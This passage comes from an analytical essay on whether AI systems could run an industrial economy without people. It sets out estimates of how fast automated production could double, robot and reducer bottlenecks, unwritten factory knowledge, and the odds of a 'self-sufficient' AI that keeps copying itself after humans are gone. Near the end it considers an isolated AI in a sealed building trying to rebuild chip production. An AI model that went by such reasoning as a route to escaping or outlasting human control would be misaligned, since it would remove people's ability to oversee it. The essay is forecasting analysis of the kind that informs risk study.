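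None of these numbers comes from observation. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies, with about 400 million people in the 1980s, are perhaps the closest to a real test. They kept making computers and chips under the embargo, which suggests that 400 million people can be enough for the technology of that time. This doesn't show that a smaller population would have failed, especially under a better economic system. The bloc also obtained some Western equipment, so it is uncertain whether even 400 million people would have been enough without it.

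In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees. She would like someone to map every human task in producing chips and power so that the number could be measured.

Copies of one AI model could supply the specialist knowledge, so the number of people may not be the right measure for AI. People without special training might do the physical work, wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could then be enough, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thinks far more people would be needed, because the remaining tasks are spread across the world. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, someone has to be there when a machine jams.

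### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all that work, the number of people would no longer limit growth. The researcher Carl Shulman describes the result in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Today, a country that doubles its factories soon runs out of workers. Once machines can do every job, including building more machines, the economy can grow as quickly as it can copy all its parts. Some complex organisms copy themselves in days, so Shulman thinks a machine economy might eventually copy itself every few months.

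He answers the objection that nobody could build so much so fast by arguing that a larger workforce builds more. Ten million early humans with hand axes would have found today's output equally incredible. He expects physics to set the limit, because a large enough machine economy would give off more heat than the Earth could safely get rid of.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson divided the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 report for Forethought. First, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive, perhaps raising physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The last stage rests mostly on analogies with biology and is much more speculative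 than the others.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated the doubling time from data on American industry. His method is easiest to follow in an economy with one product. Let a be the share of each year's output that goes into materials and replacing worn-out equipment, and b the number of years of output that the economy's equipment is worth. If everything left over becomes new equipment, then:

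growth rate = (1 − a) / b

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.7, for example, the economy grows at a rate of 0.71 a year and doubles in about twelve months. In his real calculation, Binder worked out the mix of 402 industries in which all of them can grow together. Using production methods from 2017, he found that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The result would hardly change even if robots and computer chips cost ten times as much as he assumed. An economy that reinvested half of its output would still double every 20 months.

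80,000 Hours describes a more cautious result from Epoch AI, in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would raise growth to about 30% a year in a standard growth model.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as described by 80,000 Hours | About 2.6 years | Cheap general-purpose robots |
| Binder | About 1 year, under 2 with delays | Full automation with 2017 methods |
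| Hadshar and Davidson | About 1 year, later days or weeks | Current technology, then microscopic machines |
| Shulman | A few months | Machines that copy themselves almost as fast as organisms |

The first three estimates begin at about one to three years, but they are not independent confirmation that it will happen. All three assume that robots can do essentially every task in the production process, which sceptics doubt.

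### Missing parts and unwritten knowledge

A table of 402 industries may also be too coarse to show that a single part is missing. Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, production would reach 500,000 a year in about two and a half years, and then be limited by a shortage of high-precision reducers, the compact gears that let a small motor move an arm slowly and accurately. Epoch AI expects suppliers to make more reducers as demand grows, but an isolated economy might have no supplier.

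Binder considers a case in which people must still do one task in twenty. He argues that workers whom robots had replaced elsewhere could move to the remaining tasks, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is reasonable for a whole economy, but it doesn't work for a site without people, where one essential task that robots can't do stops everything that depends on it.

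In January 2026, Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to name an AI economy with no such gaps "self-sufficient". If every human suddenly died, its AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. To do so, they would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make wafers and build more data centres. She thinks this could be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

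Some of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that they are not very useful yet because of their software, which AI progress would fix. Lee thinks that their bodies are also a problem, because hands are hard to imitate and a robot that breaks down every week is not worth having. He once wrote about delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company making them had grown a lot, but its robots were still uncommon.

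Lee also thinks that if everyone who worked in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. China's use of former ASML engineers on its extreme ultraviolet project suggests how valuable such experience is. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since a shortage of chips is holding them back, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument about training is convincing only if the training happens before the AI loses contact.

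Trial and error also takes time that faster thinking can't remove. A wafer commonly takes two or three months to pass through an advanced factory, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips before correcting a mistake would get only four to six rounds of correction a year. Engineers speed this up by measuring wafers along the way and trying many settings at once. A clever AI would presumably choose better experiments, but it would need a factory to run them in.

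### The world's factories or a sealed building

The doubling times describe an economy that already has at least one of everything it needs. Binder starts with US industry and in effect assumes that it could also make equivalents of what the country now imports. Even then, he expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years. 80,000 Hours points to the world's car factories, which make 90 million cars a year and might be able to make at least 100 million human-sized robots instead. Cotra's self-sufficient AI likewise starts in a world that already has many mines, power stations and chip factories, and enough robots to operate them.

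An economy like that would still have its division of labour, even without people. Hanson's objection to small self-sufficient groups therefore does not apply to it, and its growth would not show that a small group could do the same. A company that took over a continent's industry could plausibly replace its hardware. An AI in a sealed building would have computers, cooling equipment and perhaps a workshop, but no chip factory that it could expand through reinvestment.

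If such an AI had robots and could reach raw materials, it could try to build up from simple tools, as Metzger and colleagues proposed for the Moon. Their plan takes about twenty years and relies on deliveries along the way. If 9% of its remaining chips failed each year, an AI would lose about 85% of them in that time. At the rate Cui and colleagues found for H100s, it would lose about 15%, if the chips did not start failing faster with age and something kept the power and cooling running.
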